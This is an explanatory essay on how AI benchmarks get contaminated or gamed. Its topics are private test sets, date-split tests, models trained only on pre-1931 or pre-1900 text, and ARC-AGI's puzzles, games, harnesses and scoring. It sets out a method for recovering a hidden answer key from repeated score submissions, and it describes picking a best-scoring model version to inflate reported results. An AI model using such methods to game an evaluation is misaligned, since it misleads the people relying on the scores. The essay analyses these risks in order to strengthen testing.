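To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the problems there. The developer does not receive the solutions, but it could keep the problems and its model's attempts at them. DeepSeek lets others host its models, so Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security". Epoch had no such option for GPT-5 Pro, so OpenAI had the held-out problems during each run for at least as long as the model took to answer them. Only contracts and trust then prevent a developer from studying the problems or training on them.

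Scores also reveal information about a test, even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and tests them all on 100 secret questions. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 20 will typically be about 59%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the public will think it is about 9 points better than it is, because it would score about 50% on new questions. The effect is smaller if all the versions tend to succeed on the same questions, but picking the best score never lowers the expected result.

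A dishonest developer could go further and work out the answers from the scores. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions and its owner reveals only the total score. The developer submits a list of answers, then changes the first one and submits the list again. If the total rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. Repeating this for every question reveals the entire answer key after 101 submissions, even if the developer never sees the questions. FrontierMath resists this method because its answers are often large numbers. One public problem had the answer 281,718,171,540 before Epoch corrected its wording, and ruling out one wrong number hardly helps anyone find the right one. But large answers do not prevent a developer from choosing the best-scoring version of its system.

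The usual defence is to limit how often anyone may take the test and to keep some questions for a single final use. This becomes expensive when every new model needs fresh questions and a mathematician must spend days on each one. Other benchmarks face the same trade-off, including the ARC puzzles, which also have private sets. Unsolved problems partly avoid this trade-off because they have no answer key that could leak.

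### Problems newer than the model

A cheaper approach is to test each model on problems that people publish anyway, using only those that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues launched in 2024, made this popular for programming. It collected problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and CodeForces and recorded when each had appeared, so a tester could plot a model's score by month of publication and look for a fall at the cutoff. Jain and colleagues saw such a fall for DeepSeek's models of the time, whose scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published from about September 2023. MathArena, by Balunović and colleagues, applies the same idea to newly held mathematics competitions.

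A fall in a model's score after its training cutoff could also mean that the later problems are harder. Comparing two models with different cutoffs can separate these explanations. Suppose one model's data ends in March and the other's in September. If both do worse on problems from April onwards, those problems may be harder. But if the first model does worse on problems from April onwards and the second only on those from October onwards, difficulty cannot be the reason, because both models attempted the same problems.

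New competition problems are also scarce. Each year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30 problems across its two papers, so a model that scores 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15 points either way. Each set can also serve as a fresh test only once, because participants discuss the solutions online within hours.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (September 2026), Adikari and Herath tested three inexpensive models on Project Euler, a website of numbered puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Java programs for 992 of the first 1,000 puzzles. Adikari and Herath told the models to write down their first attempt without checking it, and not to put in answers they already knew. Nevertheless, 38.4% of the 7,593 programs did not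 compute the value they returned, and many just returned a constant.

Adikari and Herath compared 1,843 of these constants with the published answers. For puzzles 1 to 100, 44.3% matched, but from puzzle 401 onwards only 0.1% did. The answers usually have many digits, so 44.3% is far more than blind guessing would produce. The researchers conclude that the models recalled the answers to the early puzzles, which people have discussed online for about two decades, and invented answers to the later ones. For 792 puzzles, GPT-5.4 mini, for example, wrote a formula that turned the puzzle's number into a plausible-looking answer without using the puzzle itself, and none of the results was correct.

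Recall is the most likely explanation for most of the matches, but the early puzzles are also by far the easiest. The first asks for the sum of all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000. The answer is 233,168, which is the sum of the multiples of 3 (166,833) and the multiples of 5 (99,500), minus the multiples of 15 (33,165), which were counted twice. A model could work this out before it writes any code, so a correct constant does not prove that it had memorised the answer. A program that computes its answer may also be a copy of one from the web. In one setup, GPT-5.4 mini wrote real programs for 128 puzzles, all among the first 200, and 90.6% of those programs gave the right answer. There is no way to tell from the study how many of them the model had learned from other people's solutions.

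The matches were also very uneven. In one setup, 15 of GPT-5.4 mini's 16 constants were correct, whereas none of the 387 that Claude Haiku returned through the programming tool Cursor were. Adikari and Herath ran each setup only once, and some of their figures conflict. One table lists 76 correct answers for Claude Haiku in a setup where a chart shows none. They also did not sort the puzzles by the models' cutoff dates, so the contrast between early and late puzzles is better evidence of how widely answers had spread, and of difficulty, than of any effect of the cutoff itself.

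A model's knowledge cutoff is hard to pin down. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study in which Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected dated versions of the same documents and measured how well various models predicted each one. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. If perplexity starts to rise with newer versions, the model's knowledge of the subject probably ends around that point. This was often much earlier than the developer's stated cutoff. Recent web crawls contain many old pages, and the programs that remove near-duplicates may keep an old version and discard the new one.

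This kind of error means that a model's knowledge ends earlier than its stated cutoff, which does no harm to a test made of problems from after that date. It can hide contamination when a tester compares scores on problems from before and after the cutoff, because some of the older problems may be new to the model too. The error is more dangerous when the model has seen material from after its stated cutoff. This can happen if a developer states the cutoff of the pretraining text and then fine-tunes the model on newer problems, or updates the model without changing its name. The study by Cheng and colleagues does not measure how often this happens. A tester can reduce the risk by using only problems that appeared after the model's release and by turning off its internet access.

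Even a reliable date applies only to the problem, not to the ideas needed to solve it. Someone who sets a competition paper in October 2026 has usually solved hundreds of older ones, and may build a new problem around a trick from 1985. A problem about two pumps filling a reservoir may be written after the training cutoff, but a model that has learned to add rates can solve it with the same method. Date-split tests can therefore give good evidence that the problem and its answer were not in the training data, but little evidence that the decisive idea was also absent.

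### Models older than the discovery

Historical ideas can also be used to test for that. If a model learned only from text written before a discovery, it cannot have read the discoverer's own version of the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard success as proof of artificial general intelligence. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* assumes the model would fail, asserting that language models cannot write about scientific breakthroughs that have yet to happen. Nobody has yet trained a model that could settle the question.

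*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. In April 2026, talkie was the largest model trained only on old text that its creators knew of. They chose the 1931 cutoff because American copyright on earlier works has expired. Talkie is unsuitable for Hassabis's test because its training text includes 15 years of writing about general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later inventions instead, such as a helicopter patent from 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for xerography, a photocopying process. They have not reported that talkie came up with any of these.

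For comparison, the researchers built a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on text from today's web. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, about half of the knowledge gap disappeared. They suspect the rest comes from differences in subject matter and errors in the scanned text.

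Levine and colleagues asked models that had never read about digital computers to write Python. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than matching models trained on modern text, though the larger old-text models did slightly better than the smaller ones. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

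Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but the line of code contains only four arithmetic operators. A model that copied the line and sometimes changed an operator at random could easily produce the right version in 100 attempts. The result would be more convincing if the model got it right in most attempts, or also inverted functions that take more than one change. A great advantage of this experiment over asking for a physical theory is that a computer can run the program and check the result.

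Another of their measurements also needs no human judge. They calculated how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the curve levelled off. A similar measure could test whether a true later discovery is less surprising to a model than a false one described in similar language. That would be weaker evidence than having the model propose the discovery, but it would avoid arguments over how to interpret the model's answers.

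Michael Hla's GPT-1900 goes back further, to a time before relativity and almost all of quantum theory. Hla trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model first on old text, then on old physics texts, and then on example questions and answers. Finally, he used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* by mhla (Hla's account name), the prompts present evidence such as radioactive decay or the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model then has to explain why the physics it knows fails to account for this evidence. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

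Explaining why an old theory fails is a different task from inventing its replacement, so the score does not mean that the model discovered quantum theory. The score is also probably somewhat too high, because Hla picked this version from the point in training where the evaluation score peaked. The score of the best of 20 versions in the earlier example was too high for the same reason.

### Why either result would be disputed

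If such a model failed to find relativity, the cause might just be a lack of text. GPT-1900's general training used 22 billion tokens and talkie's used 260 billion, while modern models train on trillions. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the models that now prove theorems. The text is also of poor quality because it comes from scanned pages. In one experiment, training on text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people, although a simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. An English collection also contains few of the original papers on relativity's background, since Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German.

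If the model succeeded, critics would suspect that its training data had included later knowledge. Levine and colleagues call such models contamination-free by construction, but their own results show how hard that is to achieve. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list his New Deal laws. Such facts can come from a modern introduction to an old book, or from a document with the wrong date. Better scanning software based on modern AI also sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription. Hla had the same problem. He describes the training text for the version that scored 0.58 as pre-1900, but according to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model, apparently the same one, includes some later data. He has since trained a cleaner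 model from scratch.

Unlike a few facts about Roosevelt, a single paragraph about curved space might help someone derive relativity. Outsiders would need to search the training text to find such paragraphs. According to a quote on Simon Willison's weblog, Levine promised to publish more about talkie's sources and, as far as possible, to share the data or at least the programs needed to reproduce it.

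Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. For talkie, Levine and colleagues first took question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias of the period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the model's replies, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period, and an earlier version started writing numbered lists like those on modern websites. A judge that rewards answers to physics questions can steer the model towards modern explanations without stating them, though rewarding clear answers may not reveal any physics.

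The prompt can give away even more. In 1900, physicists had many unexplained observations, and nobody knew which would overturn the existing theory. Hla prompts the model with the ones that did and tells it that its physics cannot explain them. Choosing the right puzzle is part of a discovery, and here the experimenter has already done it. A prompt that asked whether a falling person feels gravity would have the same problem. For a fair comparison with Einstein, the tester would have to ask an open question, such as what is wrong with current physics, and accept that most answers would not lead to a discovery.

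A judge who knows the theory can read it into a model's vague answers. If a model wrote that light "comes in portions", a generous judge might credit it with quantum theory, although Newton had also thought that light consisted of particles. Testers could mix the model's answers with speculations by real physicists of the period and ask judges to rate them without knowing which is which. They could also ask the model for a specific number. Einstein's finished theory accounts for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, and implies that the Sun bends starlight by about 1.7 arcseconds, twice what he had calculated in 1911. If a model given the 1911 paper derived the correct value, the result would be hard to dismiss.

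### Did relativity require more than data?

Some researchers doubt that a language model could pass Hassabis's test even with unlimited old text. Tom Zahavy, who works at Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, argues this from the history of general relativity in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from given rules, induction, which finds rules in many observations, and abduction, which proposes a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but he argues that neither kind of reasoning could have produced Einstein's starting assumptions.

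Induction needs observations that contradict the existing theory, and almost none contradicted Newton's. An object's inertial mass, mᵢ, is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's laws give mᵢ · a = m_g · g, so if the two masses are equal, everything falls with the same acceleration, g. Experiments had confirmed that equality to about one part in a billion. The one known failure was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction could not help either, because it starts from a theory's assumptions and cannot replace them.

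In Zahavy's account, Einstein relied on his ability to imagine a physical experience. In 1907 he realized that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. To a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space, dropped objects would appear to fall exactly as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which explained why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy believes that a system with only text cannot take such a step, and that AI will need simulated worlds in which it can act. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but not that they can invent a cause for which no words exist yet.

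The historical part of this argument is strong. Data did not determine which theory to choose even for special relativity, where an experiment had contradicted expectations. In 1887, Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects become shorter, which would cancel the expected effect. Einstein's 1905 theory dropped the ether. Both theories explained the result, so physicists needed another reason to prefer one.

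One candidate is simplicity. Einstein's theory explains gravity and inertia together, and a program that searched for the shortest description of both might find it. Zahavy replies that the theory looks simple only in hindsight. For years Einstein's equations became more complicated, and a program searching for a shorter theory would have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan to Newton's theory and stopped. This is a good objection to a program that must improve its theory at every step, but search programs do not have to work that way. A chess program will give up its queen if it finds a win several moves later, although searching that far ahead is much harder in physics.

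The argument from how Einstein thought to what language models cannot do is weaker. Einstein said that words played little part in his thinking, but this doesn't show that nobody could reach the same idea through words. People had described falls from roofs long before 1907, and the equality of the two masses was in print. An experimental error was also not the only possible reason to look for a new theory. Zahavy himself writes that Einstein was troubled by a conflict between theories, since Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance while electromagnetism works through fields. He thinks an AI system searching the literature could plausibly find such contradictions, but not choose the right assumptions to resolve them. He argues for that last claim but did not test any model. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes a related point from his own life. He was an excellent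 student, but as a researcher he found that he could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations. His experience suggests that good exam results are a poor guide to originality, but this applies to people as much as to machines.

Zahavy also concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. By 1911, the cutoff Hassabis chose, Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent, in a 1907 review article, and much of the mathematics of curved space existed. A model trained up to 1911 could therefore have read about the step that Zahavy thinks it cannot take. It would still have to search for equations that fit, which took Einstein years of errors but is closer to what current systems do well. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would make the model find the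 idea for itself, with slightly less text to learn from.

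## Puzzles and games whose rules are not given

Testers can ask for many small discoveries by inventing rules, showing only their effects, and leaving the solver to work them out. The longest-running test of this kind for AI is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which Chollet published in 2019 alongside his measure of intelligence. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that he set up with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The designers want problems that ordinary people find easy and that the solver cannot answer from memory.

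### From one rule to several

A puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then receives a new input and has to produce the matching output, cell by cell. Language models usually get the grids as digits, one for each of ten colours. Here are two pairs from a made-up puzzle, in which 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

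```
Pair 1                      Pair 2
Input        Output         Input        Output
3 3 0 0 0    3 3 0 0 0      3 0 0 0 3    6 0 0 0 3
0 0 0 3 0    0 0 0 6 0      3 3 0 0 3    6 6 0 0 3
0 0 3 3 0    0 0 6 6 0      3 0 0 0 0    6 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 3 0    0 0 0 6 0      3 0 0 3 0    6 0 0 3 0
3 0 0 0 0    3 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
```

In the first pair, one of three green shapes turns magenta. It is the largest, but it is also the furthest right, the only one with four cells and the only one that doesn't touch the edge. The second pair rules out the last three explanations, because its magenta shape has five cells and lies along the left edge. "The tallest shape" still fits both pairs, so a fair puzzle would need a third pair in which the largest shape is wide and flat. Once the solver has settled on a rule, applying it to the new grid is easy.

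Solving these puzzles requires only ideas that small children have, such as that adjacent cells form one object and that one object can be bigger than another. Memorized answers don't help because each puzzle has its own rule, and two or three example pairs are far too few for the kind of learning used in pretraining.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, reports that the best score was 20% in 2020 and only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet credited o3 with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked. He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles.

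ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that a puzzle may now need several steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, so the solver cannot predict the output without carrying them all out. In the made-up puzzle, for example, the largest shape might slide until it hits another and then take that shape's colour. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for language models that did not reason at length and 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro, which did.

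ARC Prize describes its puzzles as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one, but the human panel for ARC-AGI-2 averaged 60%, according to eWeek.

### Practising on look-alikes

ARC Prize scores models on puzzles it keeps private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the third version of its benchmark, argues that keeping grid puzzles private is no longer enough. A developer can ask a model to write and solve new puzzles in the same style, keep the solutions that a checking program confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind those solutions, and repeat the process to produce millions of puzzles.

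Suppose that puzzle writers build each rule from three steps, each chosen from the same 50 possibilities (pick the largest shape, mirror it, change its colour and so on). There are then 50³, or 125,000, different rules, and a developer who generates a million puzzles at random will cover each rule about eight times on average. A model trained on those puzzles has probably practised the rule behind a private test puzzle several times, which makes the puzzle in-distribution even if it has never leaked and its grids appear nowhere in the training data. A correct answer still shows skill at a type of puzzle the model has practised heavily, but ARC was meant to test how a solver handles a rule it has never met.

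Longer rules are harder to cover with training puzzles. If a rule has five steps, each chosen from 50, there are more than 300 million possible rules, and a million puzzles can cover at most 0.3% of them. But a model that has practised every step, and practised chaining steps together, may not need to have seen the whole chain. A team from Nvidia won ARC Prize's 2025 competition, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. They trained it on synthetic puzzles, then trained it a little more during the test.

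ARC Prize believes that frontier models have had this kind of practice, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model used ARC's colour code, so it had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. But the public puzzles and discussions of them use the same code, and a model could learn it from ordinary web pages without practising on a million similar puzzles. The line is therefore good evidence that the model had been exposed to the format, but it doesn't show how many points that exposure added to the model's score.

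### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action. The action can be one of five keys, an undo command or a click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't matter.

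Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, describe FT09, one of the public games. Clicking a tile changes its colour, which most players would discover on the first click. The goal is harder to work out, because the player has to guess that the small patterned tiles among the others indicate which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. In later levels, some clicks change several tiles at once, so the player has to revise a rule that has worked until then.

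The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to prevent players from winning by luck. A program that plays at random should not complete a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

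Each game also had to be new, both compared with existing video games and with the rest of the set. The designers' practical test for this echoes Chollet's use of program length. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This standard is lenient. If each separate solution has 100 lines, the games are too similar only if a joint program can solve both in 100 lines or fewer. Two games whose solutions had 80 lines in common would need a joint program of about 120 lines, and would count as distinct.

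ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models. As with FrontierMath, the developers of those models receive the games during the test. The last 55, for the foundation's own competition, are fully private. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on copies of the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles. But a developer could generate thousands of varied small games, and some would probably resemble the private ones. ARC Prize says it will discount scores that come from such training "to the extent possible", but it may not be able to do this well because it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. It also depends on some of the companies it tests. ARC Prize has announced that five AI laboratories sponsor ARC-AGI-3 and that an independent academic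 panel will audit its testing.

### Scoring by the number of actions

In a 2025 preview competition, agents earned points for completing levels, and the number of actions they took mattered only for breaking ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that an agent could take up to 96,000 actions in one game. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those actions as it could. An agent can complete levels this way without understanding why it won.

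The final version therefore compares the number of actions with that of human beginners. Ten members of the public tried each game once, in a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and the median person sets the baseline, h. (If the number of people is even, it uses the less efficient of the middle two.) A model that completes the level in a actions scores

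S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and the model takes 25, h / a is 0.8 and the level score is 0.8², or 0.64. If the model took 40 actions, the score would be only 0.25, because squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves. A model that doesn't complete the level scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game of n levels, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and the game score is

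E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

with the further rule that E cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model plays a game of five levels. It matches the baseline on level 1 (a score of 1), takes twice the baseline on level 2 (0.25), takes 25 actions instead of 20 on level 3 (0.64), and gets stuck on level 4. Its game score is (1 + 0.5 + 1.92) / 15, or about 23%. The limit for completing three levels out of five is 6 / 15, or 40%, so it makes no difference here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

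The paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so the actual maximum is about 132%. Extra points on one level can therefore make up for a slow performance on another, so a model can score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level.

The baseline is also more demanding than "the median person" suggests, because people who gave up on a level don't count towards it. ARC Prize kept a game if two of its ten testers finished it. Someone who completes every level but takes one and a half times the baseline scores 44%. OpenAI estimates from the published logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%, so 100% is the score of a good beginner rather than a typical one.

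This system counts only the moves a model makes in the game, so the model can write thousands of words of analysis or test a plan internally without penalty. ARC Prize chose this so that it could compare people and machines on one scale, but it means a slow, expensive model scores as well as a quick one that makes the same moves.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

No model scored 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives its earlier score of 0.25%, which ARC Prize calculated using the second-best of the ten testers as the baseline. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to the median tester and recalculated the scores.

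Recordings of the games suggest why the scores were so low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools read the recordings first, and a person checked their findings. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Familiar material in the training data made the models play worse in these games, whereas in the earlier sections it made models look better than they were.

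In another game, ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't prevent a win there, but the second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines, and the model never recovered. In a test made of single puzzles, the first win would have counted as a success. A series of levels that share the same rules can reveal when a solver has won despite misunderstanding them.

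The scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results for Astra on the semi-private games, which differ only in the harness, the software around the model. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple connection to the game, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long. The table gives the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars:

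| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

ARC Prize reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that it took 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

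The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the proper comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is a large improvement in about two months, and the harness cannot explain it.

### Does the harness help, or does its absence hinder?

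OpenAI had objected to the official setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures would fit, and a level can take 50 moves.

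OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. These two scores are comparable because OpenAI used the same model and games for both. Sol's 38.3% is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, although reports used the two to put Sol ahead, because Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, which are harder.

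ARC Prize bases its case for a plain harness on a different kind of software. A team at Duke University built a harness in which the model can write Python code to search and reorganise its record of the game. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, but on another, BP35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize had given harness builders three public games and withheld the others, and it found that results varied sharply between the games the builders had seen and those they had not. It concluded that people can build their own understanding of a game into the software, and that the score then partly measures those people. As an extreme example, ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves.

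For the same reason, perfect scores on the public games mean little by themselves. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on them with a harness built by Nvidia, and Lehmann and Vahdati list other harnesses that reached 100% with Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after human developers steered their design. Unlike a replay, these systems had to play the games. But their builders could watch them fail at a public game, change the software and try again, while a player in the test centre got only one attempt.

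The two arguments are more compatible than they may seem. OpenAI's settings contain no information about any game. The people tested could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, which does not count as outside help. If the aim is to compare a model with a person, it is hard to justify removing this ability from the model. A tool written for ARC's grids, or advice on how to explore them, is different because it contains information that the player was supposed to discover.

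Chollet drew nearly the same line when he replied to OpenAI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, because their settings differ, but considers it acceptable if the testers report settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. (Live Science describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web notes that it uses documented features. Any customer can turn these features on, but they are OpenAI's and work with its models.)

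The results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation. In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%, as expected if the model had to work out the game again on every turn. When its memory was preserved, the score hardly depended on reasoning effort. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning turned off. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of earlier moves. But preserved memory cannot fully explain the 99.9%, because Sol also had its memory preserved in OpenAI's own test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games.

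The dispute would matter less if a model could build its own harness, because the software would no longer contain a person's understanding of the games. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, three times each. The model received a nearly empty workspace and a general programming tool, and had to write a harness and then play through it. It saw how the harness performed on five of the 25 public games and could revise it twice. The other 20 were not used in the revisions.

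The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. On average, the first versions scored about 26% on the five development games and 25% on the other 20. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the others (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). So the models mostly adapted their software to the games they had seen, much as human harness builders do. Some revisions made the harnesses much worse. When the researchers retested one of these harnesses, the second revision again scored about 17 points below the original. No model ever chose to keep its existing version, although picking the version with the best development score would have raised the average gain on the other games to 4.5 points.

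The near-perfect scores show that some models don't need a human engineer. But all 25 games had been public for months, and the 20 test games were withheld only from the revision process, so the models' training data may have included information about them.

### What a win shows, and what it cannot

A model that completes dozens of unpublished games in fewer moves than human beginners is adapting to those games. It has no stored list of moves to follow, the game itself checks every win, and success across 55 games rules out luck. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them, which looks like building a theory of the game. These results contradict critics' claim in March that language models could not learn an unfamiliar game as they played.

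It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The score measures what a model needs within a game but not its earlier practice, whereas Chollet's formula counts both. For some games, ARC Prize has estimated the fewest actions that a player who already knew the rules would need. A newcomer should need more, because it has to use some actions to find out what the controls do. If a model came close to the minimum in game after game, that would suggest it had met very similar games in training. Taking half as many actions as people doesn't settle the question, because people also waste actions after they have understood a game.

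These games also test a narrow kind of discovery. Someone designed each rule, so a player who finds it has an idea that its designer had first. The paper lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, but the prompt tells the model to win, and the game has a fixed winning condition. The player has to identify that condition but never has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so no experiment gives a misleading result. Most of the games take a person only a few minutes, so they reveal little about whether a solver could pursue an idea for months.

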